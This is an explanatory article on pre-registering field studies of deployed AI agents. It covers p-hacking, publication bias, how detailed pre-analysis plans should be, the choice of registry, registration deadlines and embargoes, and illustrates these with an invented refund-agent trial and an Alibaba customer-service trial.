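# Pre-registration for field studies of deployed AI agents

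## What pre-registration is and why studies of deployed agents need it

Pre-registration means publicly stating what a study will test, and how, before anyone knows the results. Medical researchers adopted it for drug trials in the 2000s, and psychologists and economists followed in the next decade. Studies of deployed AI agents are a new candidate for pre-registration because they share the weaknesses that led those fields to adopt it. They also have several weaknesses of their own, most of which arise from who holds the data and how many choices researchers can still make after the data are collected.

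### Agents, field studies and randomised trials

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of several steps, and it takes actions rather than only giving advice. For example, a customer-support agent reads a complaint, looks up the order, decides whether the shop owes the customer money and then pays it. Software that only drafts a reply for a support worker to edit is an assistant. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) draw much the same boundary in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. With an assistive tool, the human still decides and talks to the customer, whereas an agent does both. The developer builds the model or agent, and the operator is the organisation that puts it to work, though sometimes one company is both.

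A field study observes an agent doing real work in its ordinary setting, such as a firm, clinic, school or software project. Laboratory results are a poor substitute for field results. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of AI coding assistants. The tools raised productivity by 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory experiments, compared with 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Neither field estimate differed detectably from zero, and both are imprecise because only seven of the 14 studies came from outside the laboratory. Even so, a firm that bought an agent based on the laboratory estimate would be taking a risk.

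Some field studies are randomised trials, in which chance decides which workers (or customers, or schools) get the agent and which do not. The two groups start out alike except for chance differences, so any later difference beyond chance can be attributed to the agent. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, ask researchers to distinguish two weaker designs from randomised trials. A pilot is a small first deployment that shows whether the system can run at all. The people running it adapt as they go, and its numbers are a poor guide to effectiveness. A before–after comparison sets the months before launch against the months after. It mixes the agent's effect with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime, including any improvement that was already under way.

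The following example, used throughout, is invented, including its numbers. A retailer has 200 support workers who settle refund requests. It randomly assigns 100 of them to supervise an agent that settles the requests, while the other 100 go on as before. The study team randomly selects 20 cases from each worker, 4,000 in all, and graders mark every decision right or wrong. Without the agent, 70% of decisions are right. The retailer wants to know what percentage are right with the agent.

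A real counterpart is the randomised trial that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran in August 2024 with 647 customer-service workers on its Taobao marketplace. For 17 days, 302 of them supervised an agent that handled standardised requests, while they answered all other chats themselves. The remaining 345 answered all their chats without the agent. Wang and colleagues analysed the 680,676 chats.

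### Registration, plans and two kinds of analysis

Registration is a dated public record of a planned study and how it will be run, made before anyone knows the results. A pre-analysis plan is more detailed. It sets out which hypotheses researchers will test and by what method, and they fix it before they see the outcome data. People use "pre-registration" for either, and usage varies by field. Psychologists use it for filing a full analysis plan. J-PAL's *Trial registration*, a guide from a research network known for its trials of anti-poverty programmes, counts an entry of any date as a registration and keeps "pre-registration" for entries that precede the intervention. A study described as "registered" may therefore have been registered after the intervention began, which readers can check from the entry's date.

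For the refund trial, the registry entry would state that the retailer is comparing 100 workers who have an agent with 100 who do not, and that the primary outcome, the measure used to judge the main claim, is the share of right decisions. The plan would add details such as the statistical test and what to do about a worker who quits halfway.

A pre-registered plan lets readers distinguish confirmatory analyses, which the researchers fixed in advance, from exploratory ones, which they chose after seeing data. The comparison of right decisions between the two groups is confirmatory. If the analyst then notices that workers hired in the past year do better with the agent than veterans do, that finding is exploratory. It may well be true, but the analyst found it while looking through many subgroups, some of which would show a gap by luck alone, so it needs to be tested on fresh data before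 the retailer reorganises its staff around it.

Some researchers dislike the arrangement for this reason. Goldin-Meadow, then president of the Association for Psychological Science, feared in 2016 that pre-registration would "stifle discovery". Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2017), in *Psychology's Renaissance*, reply that pre-registrations "do not tie researchers' hands, but merely uncover readers' eyes". The retailer's analyst can still explore the data and publish what turns up, provided it is labelled as exploratory.

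### P-hacking

P-hacking means trying analyses until one is statistically significant, then reporting only that one. By convention, a result is significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. A researcher who runs a single test of a useless treatment therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive.

Nelson and colleagues show how having more than one try increases false positives, using 15,000 simulated experiments in which the treatment has no effect. A researcher who can choose between two outcome measures and their average finds a significant effect 9.5% of the time. The rate rises to 60.7% if the researcher can also add ten subjects per group when the first result isn't significant, drop one of three conditions, and choose whether to adjust for gender. Nelson and colleagues had earlier used this kind of flexibility in two real experiments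 and found significant evidence that listening to a song changes a person's age.

None of this requires bad faith. Nelson and colleagues say they p-hacked for years without understanding its effects, and they cite a survey in which about 65% of psychologists admitted to dropping an outcome measure when they reported a study. In the refund trial, suppose the agent makes no difference to accuracy. The analyst might leave out workers who were on holiday for part of the trial, then look only at large refunds, where mistakes cost most. Both choices are sensible. The analyst might then count the borderline decisions as right. If one of these comparisons crosses the 5% significance threshold and goes into the report, the finding is worthless even though nobody lied.

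### Publication bias

Publication bias affects whole studies. Those with welcome results are more likely to be published. The bias is hard to measure because doing so requires knowing about the unpublished studies. Antidepressants are a useful exception, because a company seeking US approval for a drug must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whether or not it publishes them.

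Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, compared the FDA's files on antidepressant trials with the journal articles. For 12 older drugs, the journals accurately reported nearly all the positive trials but only four of the 37 that were not positive. The average effect of these drugs was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. Reporting was more accurate for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013, with all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 others reported accurately. Of the remaining eight trials, six were never published, and two appeared only in a pooled article that led with a significant result from a secondary method of analysis.

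Whether unpublished studies or p-hacking is the worse problem depends on the field. Nelson and colleagues think psychologists blamed unpublished studies for too long. "Most failed studies are not missing", they write, but have been p-hacked into successes and published. In companies, unpublished studies may well be the bigger problem, since a retailer doesn't depend on publishing and loses little by shelving a bad result. A registry entry leaves a record of the shelved study, and a pre-analysis plan lets readers spot p-hacking, though economists still argue over how well either works in practice.

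Evidence of publication bias in studies of AI tools is thin so far. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) raises the possibility that good results reach the public more easily, especially when the tool's vendor ran the study, but does not measure this. Maier and colleagues tested for bias among the coding studies using two methods. One detected the lopsided pattern that missing studies would leave, but the other found no missing studies. Differences between the studies' settings could also produce that pattern.

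### From drug trials to economics

The US government's public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but few researchers used it until journals began to require registration. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that it would make registration a condition of publication, and from 2005 investigators had to deposit their trial's design before the first patient enrolled (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007, *Clinical trial registration*). Registrations rose by 73% within five months, according to Turner and colleagues, and in 2007 a US statute required registration for many trials.

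Economists adopted pre-registration about a decade later. In April 2012, the American Economic Association's executive committee concluded that existing registries did not suit the social sciences and decided to create a new one, according to the association's *About the registry*. The registry, a joint project with J-PAL, opened in 2013 and held more than 7,400 registrations by its tenth anniversary, according to J-PAL's *Celebrating a decade of the AEA RCT Registry*. The association's journals require field experiments to be registered, but their deadline is looser than the medical one. Authors must register before they submit the paper, which may be long after they have seen the results. Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025) surveyed 19 leading journals in *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics* and found seven papers with a pre-registered experiment in 2017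 and 190 in 2023.

Machine learning, the field that produces the agents, has no custom of pre-registration. Wilder and Zhou point out that its conferences do not require it, and that the author checklist at NeurIPS, one of the largest, has no question about it.

Economists are registering more trials about AI. *AI RCTs Are Booming*, published in 2026 by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, counts 10,214 trials since 2019 in the American Economic Association's registry and a smaller one for development studies. Of these, 739 (7%) are about AI, but such trials are on track to make up one in five new registrations, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier. More funding is coming, including $200 million for large randomised trials from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, though not all of it will go to trials about AI.

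CGD searched the descriptions for words such as "machine learning", "chatbot" and "facial recognition", so the 739 include many systems that only predict or advise, and nobody has worked out how many are agents. The count also covers only what researchers chose to register, so it would not include a company that tests an agent on its own staff and has no plans to publish in an economics journal.

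### What is particular to studies of agents

Alibaba both developed and operated the agent in its trial. It also ran the experiment, logged the chats, decided which requests were suitable for the agent, and employed one of the paper's five authors. The day after the trial ended, it gave the agent to all its workers. None of this makes the analysis wrong, but outsiders cannot check the logs without Alibaba's consent, and no regulator holds a second copy as the FDA did for the antidepressant trials. Alibaba could also have kept the whole trial private if the results had been embarrassing.

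A developer that sells its agent has a more obvious interest in a good result, because it helps sell the agent. The operator's managers are not neutral either if they have already paid for the agent.

Support platforms also record many possible outcomes by default, and Wilder and Zhou warn that researchers often pick an outcome because the platform stores it. Wang and colleagues describe eleven measures for each chat, from its length in seconds to the time a worker spent looking at other windows, and eight more for chats that a human took over from the agent. If an agent changes nothing and researchers test 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Outcomes from the same logs are correlated, which lowers that chance, but it stays well above 5%.

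Even without false positives, a study's conclusion can depend on which outcomes it reports. Across all chats, the Alibaba agent cut the average duration by 3.2% with no detectable change in quality. In the chats suitable for the agent, which made up under 6% of the total, duration fell by 16.8% and customers' ratings dropped by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. In the other chats, ratings rose by 0.09 points. Wang and colleagues report all of these results, but a vendor with the same data and no pre-registered plan could have published only the overall ones.

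Researchers can measure speed from time stamps, but someone has to judge quality, and the obvious measures of it disagree. Only 17% of the Alibaba chats received a customer rating. Where the agent finished the job without human help, ratings were 0.86 points lower than in comparable chats with human workers, but customers came back with the same problem about equally often. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers were rating the agent's manner more than its solutions. Neither measure shows whether a refund decision was right, so a person or a model has to read the case. Researchers who choose that grader after seeing the first results have another way to influence the findings.

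Researchers can also do much of this choosing cheaply and without readers seeing it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) makes this case for simulated experiments, in which language models stand in for human subjects and another run takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro tested whether models exhibit anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate, under 2,430 combinations of model, wording and other settings. The results ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion. The retailer can't rerun a month of real customer service, but it can try dozens of models and instructions on last year's refund requests before the trial. If a language model does the grading, the retailer can also have all 4,000 cases regraded in an afternoon.

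Finally, the agent may change during the trial. A drug's formula stays fixed, but a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists such updates among the threats to causal claims, along with workers in the comparison group who quietly use AI of their own. The AI trials in CGD's count are planned to last 11.3 months on average, long enough for more than three generations of models. If the refund agent gets a new model in the third week, the retailer can report the whole trial or only the weeks after the upgrade. Unless it has committed to one option beforehand, it can look at both sets of results before deciding.

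## How detailed a plan should be: the evidence and the dispute in economics

Economists' pre-analysis plans run from one page to more than fifty, and many registered trials have no plan at all. Supporters of detailed plans argue that a vague plan leaves researchers free to choose their results after seeing the data. Opponents reply that a detailed plan takes weeks to write and discourages researchers from following up anything they did not foresee.

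### Two opposite stories from one dataset

The case for detailed plans draws heavily on *Reshaping Institutions*, in which Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2011) used a pre-analysis plan to evaluate an aid programme meant to reform local institutions in Sierra Leone. They found that the programme improved local public goods and economic outcomes in the short run. It had no lasting effect on collective action, on how communities made decisions, or on the involvement of women and other marginalised groups. They also showed that, without the plan, they could have selected results to report that aid was good for local institutions or that it was bad, and both conclusions would have been wrong.

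Olken (2015), in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*, points out that if a programme has no effect, on average half of the false positives will favour it and half will count against it. An enthusiast and a critic who test enough outcomes can therefore each find a supporting result to publish.

The Sierra Leone exercise shows what researchers could do rather than what they usually do. *A pre-analysis plan example*, teaching material from BITSS, a group that promotes transparency in social science, reports that the World Bank evaluated the same programme without registering its evaluation and found more positive effects. It adds that it is hard to tell whether selective reporting had anything to do with the difference.

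### Registration with and without a plan

*Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examines how much plans matter in practice, using 15,992 test statistics from all 314 articles reporting randomised trials that 15 leading economics journals published from 2018 to 2021. The study counts 83 of these articles as pre-registered because their trials were registered before they ended, though only 29 were registered before they started. Of the 83, 44 had a pre-analysis plan attached to the registration. The American Economic Association's registry makes attaching a plan optional and does not vet the plans.

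Their main test is for bunching in z-statistics. A z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's imprecision, and the effect is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below -1.96. Suppose a study estimates that the refund agent raises the share of right decisions by 4 percentage points. If the standard error is 2.0 points, z is 2.0 and the result is significant, but if it is 2.1 points, z is about 1.9 and the result isn't. There is no reason for the first result to be much more likely than the second, so z-statistics from many honest studies should spread smoothly across the threshold. If there are too many just above 1.96 and too few just below, either researchers changed some analyses to get significant results or some results that fell short weren't published.

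The caliper test counts the results in a narrow band on each side of the threshold. In the main version, the bands run from 1.46 to 1.96 and from 1.96 to 2.46. Brodeur and colleagues compare the share of results in the upper band between groups of articles, adjusting for differences in journals, years and authors.

The share just above the threshold was 2 percentage points lower in pre-registered trials than in the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.449). But among the pre-registered trials, the share was about 10 points lower in those with an attached plan, and this difference was significant in four of the five versions of the test.

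Brodeur and colleagues also used economists Andrews and Kasy's method for measuring publication bias. It models the spread of underlying effects and uses gaps in the published results to estimate the ratio of a significant result's chance of being published to an insignificant result's chance. A ratio of 1 would mean no bias.

| Trials | Articles | How many times likelier a significant result is to reach print |
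|---|---|---|
| Not pre-registered | 231 | 1.67 |
| Pre-registered without a plan | 39 | 2.09 |
| Pre-registered with a plan | 44 | 1.38 |

The pre-registered trials together come out at 1.65, almost the same as the unregistered ones. Giving a study credit merely for having a registry number is therefore probably a mistake.

The evidence in favour of plans is weaker than the headline result suggests. Brodeur and colleagues had a plan of their own, but it did not include the comparison of trials with and without plans, which they label exploratory. In their caliper test, trials with a plan show less bunching at the 5% threshold than registered trials without one, but the difference vanishes at the 10% threshold. It also vanishes when the comparison group is unregistered trials.

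One possible explanation is that some researchers register with as little effort as possible to earn the credential, and that these researchers are the most inclined to p-hack. Brodeur and colleagues raise strategic registration as a question for future research. Careful researchers may also be more likely to write plans, in which case the plan reflects their care rather than causing it. If journals required plans, careless researchers would write them too, and the association might disappear.

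The caliper test also misses large distortions. If a researcher swaps one outcome for another and moves z from 0.5 to 3, the test won't detect the change because neither value is near 1.96. Brodeur and colleagues found fairly little p-hacking in these trials, so plans could not have reduced it much. Company reports, which no economics journal has screened, may differ.

Findings from medicine are also mixed. Brodeur and colleagues cite an unpublished paper by Fang and Humphreys (2015), who found that journals' registration requirements did not change the pattern of p-values near the significance thresholds. They also cite Oostrom (2022), who found that registration requirements reduced sponsorship bias, the tendency of a drug trial to favour the drug of the company that paid for it. Oostrom's finding is more relevant to agent studies, since developers have the same reason as drug companies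 to want a good result.

### What plans leave out

A plan restrains researchers only on the points it covers. Brodeur and colleagues found that some registrations named a primary outcome as broad as "health outcomes" rather than a specific one, such as the incidence of cardiac arrest. About a third of the results in pre-registered articles concerned outcomes that the registration didn't mention. But articles with specific registrations showed no less bunching of results at the 5% significance threshold than articles with vague ones, so this dataset gives little support to the idea that each added detail makes a study more trustworthy.

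Ofosu and Posner (2021), in *Pre-Analysis Plans*, coded what was clear in each of 195 plans that researchers had filed between 2011 and 2016, in the American Economic Association's registry and in one for political science. For the variables, they used Olken's test of whether two programmers given the plan would prepare the data identically, working separately and without asking any questions. The table sets their findings beside decisions that the refund trial would require.

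| What the plan should fix | Share that fixed it | In the refund trial |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment or main explanatory variable | 93% | What counts as having the agent |
| Primary outcome | 77% | What counts as a right decision |
| Statistical model | 68% | A plain difference in shares, or a regression |
| Method for standard errors | 37% | Whether 20 cases from one worker count as 20 independent ones |
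| Missing data and dropout | 25% | A worker who quits halfway |
| Chance imbalances between groups | 20% | More veterans in one group |
| Non-compliance | 13% | A worker who switches the agent off |
| Outliers | 8% | A chat left open overnight, if the study measures time |

Researchers described their intended studies well but were poor at specifying what they would do when something went wrong. In a field study of an agent, most problems are likely to involve the items in the lower half of the table.

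Many plans also listed more hypotheses than a paper could report. Ofosu and Posner found that 29% of the plans listed more than 20 hypotheses and 8% listed more than 50. Of the plans with more than five, only 29% committed the researchers to a correction for multiple testing, which requires stronger evidence for each result as the number of tests grows. A plan with 50 hypotheses and no correction makes a study look more rigorous, but it leaves the researchers nearly as much choice over which results to report as they would have without a plan.

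Ofosu and Posner were able to compare 93 of the plans with the resulting papers. In 61% of the papers, the researchers reported every primary hypothesis they had registered. The median paper omitted a quarter of all registered hypotheses, primary and secondary. In 18% of the papers, the researchers tested hypotheses that were not in the plan, and in 82% of those papers they gave no sign that the hypotheses were new. In 14 papers the statistical model differed from the planned one, and the researchers mentioned the change in only one. Journal space and referees' requests probably explain many of the omissions, but not why so few researchers disclosed their changes.

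Ofosu and Posner still think the plans did some good. Just over half met all four of their basic requirements (a clear hypothesis, outcome and treatment, and an exact model), and the alternative was no plan. Their sample comes from the first six years of the practice, and economists may have improved since.

### The case against heavy plans

Olken sees benefits in plans but also makes the best-known argument that a complete plan is impossible. Suppose a paper has a main table and ten follow-up tables. Each can come out positive, negative or zero, and the question each one addresses depends on the previous result. Planning every branch would mean writing out 3¹⁰ = 59,049 regressions, nearly all of which would be irrelevant. Events that nobody would think to plan for can also disrupt a study. In a trial of scholarships in Kenya, lightning struck a school, some people in the community connected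 it with the organisation running the programme, and several schools withdrew.

His solution is to plan one primary outcome, or a few, and treat the rest of the paper as exploratory. In medicine a second trial can test what the first one found, but social scientists rarely have the money for one. He worries that if journals discount exploratory findings, those findings may never get a proper test. This is less of a problem in studies of agents, because an operator has a steady supply of new cases. The retailer, for example, could check its finding about recent hires on next month's refunds. Researchers can also split the sample, exploring one part of the data and testing what they find on the other.

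The time that plans take is a harder objection to answer. In a 2018 survey by Ofosu and Posner, 32% of researchers reported spending two to four weeks on a typical plan, and 26% more than a month. A third said writing one had delayed a project. The Alibaba trial lasted 17 days, so its plan could have taken longer to write than the trial took to run. Still, 64% said the time was worth it, and eight in ten had found something while drafting that led them to improve the study. Only 11% felt that a plan restricted their exploration of the data "quite a bit". But just 155 of the 664 people approached replied, and most of those had written plans, so the survey probably under-represents researchers who avoided writing plans because of the effort.

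Coffman and Niederle (2015), in *Pre-analysis Plans Have Limited Upside, Especially Where Replications Are Feasible*, compare plans with two other remedies, replication and hypothesis registries. As their title indicates, they see least need for a plan where another team can repeat the experiment. That is a fair point about laboratory tests of agents, which outsiders can rerun if they have access to the same model, but it applies much less to field studies. Another team would need to find an operator willing to let it in, and the developer might have withdrawn the model by then. Critics have also argued that plans address an incentive to distort results that is common in biomedical trials but rarer in social science. A trial of a commercial agent resembles the biomedical case, because someone is trying to sell the agent.

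The most influential statement against very detailed plans is *In Praise of Moderation* (2020), by Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, economists who helped make such plans popular. They argue that it is often enough to fill in the registry's own fields, such as the primary outcomes, design, randomisation method and sample size. Some of them had written very detailed plans themselves, and they regret giving the impression that others must do the same.

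Their reasons are mostly practical. A government or charity may offer only a brief window for running a trial, and planning for unlikely contingencies takes time away from testing the survey questions or checking the randomisation. This is hardest on young researchers and those with little money. A long plan can also mislead the public. If researchers list fifty hypotheses and half of them fail, as is quite likely, the public may overlook the five that matter, even if all five hold up. Banerjee and colleagues therefore want a plan to record what researchers first intended without binding them to it.

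The obvious reply to Banerjee and colleagues is that, in Brodeur and colleagues' data, registered trials with no attached plan looked no better than unregistered ones. This reply is incomplete, because researchers can write a good short plan in the registry's fields, and Brodeur and colleagues would have counted such a trial as having no plan. If there were many such trials, however, they should have improved the results of the registered group without plans, which were the worst of the three groups. Probably few researchers use the fields as thoroughly as Banerjee and colleagues hope.

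### When someone has a stake in the result

Banerjee and colleagues make an exception for studies in which someone has a substantial stake in the result. Their examples are a partner that runs the programme, a funder, and an investigator who has already argued for a particular hypothesis. A larger stake increases the temptation to pick among results and gives readers more reason to be suspicious. They think this is probably why the FDA gives such firm guidance on analysis plans for drugs and medical devices.

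A developer that studies its own agent, as Alibaba did, clearly falls under the exception, as does one that pays academics to study it. So does the retailer if it has already bought the refund agent. An operator that is still deciding whether to buy is a harder case. It loses money if a flattering study misleads it, so the organisation as a whole wants accurate results, although the manager who proposed the agent may not. Academics are furthest from the exception when public money funds their study of volunteers using an agent that anyone can buy. They have no interested partner or funder, but they may have spent years arguing that agents help or harm workers. A stake can also favour a bad result for the agent, as when a rival developer pays for the study.

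Most field studies of agents need an operator's permission and data, so most of them probably involve at least one party with a stake in the results. This is an inference from how such studies work, and a count of who paid for them would be better evidence.

Banerjee and colleagues cannot mean that any stake in a trial's outcome, however small, calls for a detailed plan. Olken observes that a substantial share of large trials in economics involve a government, charity or firm with such a stake. Banerjee and colleagues know this from their own work and still recommend short plans as the norm.

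Readers need more from the plan in agent studies than in economics because the other checks on data mining are weaker. Olken suspects that data mining in economics is less of a problem than people might fear, partly because referees demand alternative analyses, authors share data, other teams can replicate, and theory limits which results make sense. A company that publishes a report on its own agent faces no referees and seldom releases its logs. Replication is hard for the reasons already given, and there is no settled theory of how much an agent should improve refund decisions.

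Banerjee and colleagues also recommend more detail when researchers could measure the same outcome in several ways, or when differences between subgroups are central to the study. Both conditions often apply to field studies of AI agents. Almost any judgement of quality can be measured in several ways, and subgroup differences were central to the Alibaba study, where the effect depended on whether a chat suited the agent.

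If the exception applies, filling in the registry's fields will usually not be enough, but the plan needn't run to fifty pages. Olken's 59,049 regressions come from planning every follow-up question. An interested party can do the most damage in the main comparison, which needs far less planning. In the refund trial, the analyst's four either-or choices (over holiday absences, small refunds, borderline decisions and the weeks before a model upgrade) allow 2⁴ = 16 versions of the main result. Fixing all four choices in advance would take four sentences in the plan and leave only one version. A plan of a few pages could do this, fill most of the gaps that Ofosu and Posner found, and leave everything else as exploratory.

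Operators that run several trials can save time by writing standard operating procedures, which are default rules for matters such as dropout and missing data, and citing them in each new plan. Only 3% of the plans in Ofosu and Posner's sample used them.

A plan that both sides have agreed to also protects the researcher. Olken points out that researchers often grow close to their partners and find it awkward to deliver bad news. If the retailer's managers ask for a more flattering analysis once the results are in, the analyst can point to the plan they signed. Several researchers in Ofosu and Posner's survey had used a plan this way, though most had not.

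### How far a study may depart from its plan

Most economists accept that even a good plan will fail to anticipate something. In June 2023, Imai and colleagues asked 519 experimental economists how closely researchers should follow their plans. About 83% would allow departures if researchers explain where and why they departed, and a small majority would not limit the number of departures. Over 90% wanted a pre-registration to include clear hypotheses and 66% wanted rules for excluding observations, but only 27% wanted it to list every regression and test. The respondents may have favored pre-registration more than experimental economists in general do, so support for exhaustive plans could be even lower in the wider profession.

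This tolerance depends on disclosure, and the 13 unannounced changes of model in Ofosu and Posner's sample suggest that disclosure is poor. Referees catch some departures. About 70% of the economists who had reviewed a paper with a pre-registration said they looked at the pre-registration at least some of the time. But only 25% of respondents thought a paper's appendix should compare the planned analyses with the published ones, although such a comparison is the easiest way for a reader to spot a change. Imai and colleagues checked journ
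policies in March 2025 and found two journals with instructions for reporting departures.

Banerjee and colleagues propose a remedy that suits agent studies well, which is to publish a "populated" plan, a short document that goes through the original plan, fills in each result and explains any that are missing. The main paper can then follow whatever the researchers found most interesting. The populated plan is optional in their proposal, but when no referee will read a company's report, little else seems likely to show outsiders where the study departed from its plan. If the refund agent got a new model in the third week and the plan had no rule for upgrades, the retailer could report results for the whole trial and separately for the weeks before and after the change, and label the split as unplanned.

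## Where and when to register, and what the public entry must show

A plan protects readers only if they can find it and can tell when the team wrote it. A team studying an agent can realistically register its plan in four places. The American Economic Association's registry (the AEA registry) accepts randomised trials in the social sciences. The Open Science Framework (OSF), run by the non-profit Center for Open Science, accepts studies of any design. AsPredicted, run by a research lab at the University of Pennsylvania, turns the team's answers to a few questions into a short dated form. ClinicalTrials.gov is for studies with health outcomes.

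| | AEA registry | OSF | AsPredicted | ClinicalTrials.gov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the team fills in | 15 required fields; plan optional | A template or a free-form document | Nine questions | 13 modules of fields |
| Review before posting | Clarity and consistency | None of the content | None of the content | Errors, inconsistencies, vague outcomes |
| Later changes | Allowed; old versions stay public | Allowed for answers, not for attached files | None once public | Allowed; old versions stay public |
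| What can stay hidden | Some fields until the trial ends; uploaded documents indefinitely | Everything, for up to four years | Everything, indefinitely | Some device trials, until the device is approved |

### What the registries check

The AEA RCT Registry will publish an entry even if it is vague. Its *Registration Guidelines* require a team to give its dates, outcomes, design and planned number of observations, but not the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that the study has a stated chance, usually 80%, of detecting. Since January 2017, staff have reviewed entries for clear English and consistent dates and sample sizes, but not for research quality. McKenzie (2025), in *Pre-registration and trial design*, notes that researchers decide how precisely to state their main outcomes.

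ClinicalTrials.gov is stricter on this point. Its *Protocol Registration Quality Control Review Criteria* (2018) list "Efficacy", "Satisfaction" and "Quality of Life" as inappropriate titles for an outcome. The team has to state the specific measurement, how it will combine the data (as a mean change, for instance) and the time point. In the refund trial, "accuracy" would fail, but "Percentage of refund decisions that graders mark as right, from 20 randomly drawn cases per worker, over the four weeks after launch" would probably pass. Reviewers there don't assess the scientific design either, but their rule for outcomes is the best of the four, and a team can follow it in any registry.

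AsPredicted's founders wanted pre-registration to be as easy as possible. In *AsPredicted*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) refer researchers who want more room to OSF and the AEA registry, which accept documents of any length. A team with a commercial stake in its agent will usually need that room. According to *AsPredicted*, a guide from the German economics library ZBW, the AsPredicted site also has no searchable directory, so readers can find a form only if somebody gives them the link.

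Since 16 November 2026, nobody has been able to create a new OSF project, the shared workspace where many teams kept their data and materials. Existing projects become read-only after 19 February 2027, but registrations, including embargoed ones, continue as before, according to the Center for Open Science's *OSF Project Changes*. The reason is mostly financial. Free private storage was costly to maintain, and users had never made 63% of projects public, as the Center for Open Science's *OSF changes* explains. A team that registers on OSF now should put its grading instructions and code in another repository, such as Zenodo, and link them to the registration. The team can then still update those files, whereas researchers can update a registration's answers but not its attached files, according to the OSF help page *Registration Files*.

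The AEA RCT Registry keeps every version of an entry under a public history tab, but for an uploaded plan the tab shows only that the document changed. The registry's *FAQs* advise researchers to number each version of the plan and list the changes at the top, because readers otherwise have to download both files and compare them.

### When a study counts as a clinical trial

Medical journals could treat a study of a clinic's agent that rebooks missed appointments as a clinical trial. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) counts as a clinical trial any project that assigns people to a health-related intervention to study its effect on a health outcome. ICMJE's *L. Clinical Trials* includes "process-of-care changes" among such interventions. The rule applies if the clinic measures patients' blood pressure, but probably not if it measures only how long receptionists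 spend on the telephone.

Where the rule applies, the team must register by the time the first patient consents, in ClinicalTrials.gov or a registry that the World Health Organization recognises. Neither an AEA entry nor ethics committee approval counts. ICMJE also treats a registration as inadequate if any of 24 required items is missing or uninformative. Journals can make exceptions for late registration, but these are supposed to be rare, and authors must explain the delay in print. A team that may want to report a health outcome should list it in ClinicalTrials.gov from the start, since it can't fix the omission later.

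### The latest defensible moment

Deadlines for registration differ by months or years:

| Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|
| US law, for the trials it covers | 21 days after the first participant enrols |
| Medical journals | First patient's consent |
| J-PAL's definition of pre-registration | Before the intervention starts |
| American Economic Association journals | Before the authors submit the paper |

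The latest defensible time to register a trial of an agent is before the first case that will count towards the results. The 21-day legal deadline, given in ClinicalTrials.gov's *Frequently Asked Questions*, does little harm in a drug trial whose outcomes take a year to appear, but it would be useless for most agents. Alibaba's trial lasted 17 days, so a team under that deadline could have finished the experiment before registering it. A refund agent produces outcomes within minutes, and the retailer's managers can watch them arrive on a dashboard.

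Studies without random assignment need a different rule, because the data may already exist. A researcher who wants to compare refund decisions from before and after last spring's launch should register before receiving the records. The retailer's analysts have probably seen some of those records, so the entry should state who has seen which ones. It should also state who has seen data from pilots or from trial runs on old cases. ICMJE encourages but doesn't require registration of studies in which researchers do not assign the intervention.

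A registry's time stamp proves that a document existed on a certain date, but not that nobody had looked at the data by then, because the team itself enters the start date. An operator can add evidence by giving an outsider the deployment log that shows when the agent handled its first case. The AEA registry and ICMJE both go by the date on which the team submitted its entry, so an entry submitted on time still counts as on time if the registry is slow to review it.

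A sealed plan is one that the registry has dated but not yet made public. It proves timing as well as a public plan does, provided the team later releases the same file. The AEA registry's history tab would show that someone had replaced the file, but a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file, is a more direct safeguard. The team prints the hash in the public entry, and anyone who later receives the plan can recompute it. If the team has changed even a comma, the two hashes will differ.

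### An embargo instead of permanent secrecy

Developers have secrets to protect, such as an agent's instructions and the thresholds at which it hands a case to a human. Secrecy can also protect the study. The AEA registry lets teams hide some fields until the trial is over so that participants don't read the hypotheses and change their behaviour. If the refund workers could read the grading instructions during the trial, they might write their case notes to suit the graders.

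None of this justifies hiding the study's existence, dates, sample size, primary outcome or unit of randomisation, which reveal almost nothing about how the agent works. The entry should also show whether the developer or the operator is paying for the study. A retailer that doesn't want competitors to learn it is testing an agent can withhold its name for a time and still describe itself as, say, a large retailer that has already bought the product.

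An embargoed registration becomes public on a set date, whatever the results. On OSF, a team can embargo a registration for up to four years, according to *Registration and Preregistration FAQ's*. The team can't delete the registration but can withdraw it, which leaves only basic metadata public. OSF stopped allowing new permanently private registrations on 8 June 2015, as announced in the Center for Open Science's *Important Update to Registrations on OSF*. Most agent studies need less than four years, because developers replace their models several times a year and the instructions for a particular version probably lose most of their commercial value within a year of the trial.

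The AEA registry has no such end date for confidential documents and never releases them without the investigators' permission. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *AEA RCT Registry*, the registry emails investigators when a trial reaches its planned end to remind them to publish their hidden fields. They can ignore the reminder, but some do open their plans. The history of one entry shows that a closed plan became public between January and August 2025. Another shows that the investigators opened theirs in January 2026, in the same update that marked the trial as completed. A team that prefers the AEA registry can get a firm release date by depositing the plan on OSF under embargo and linking to it in its AEA entry.

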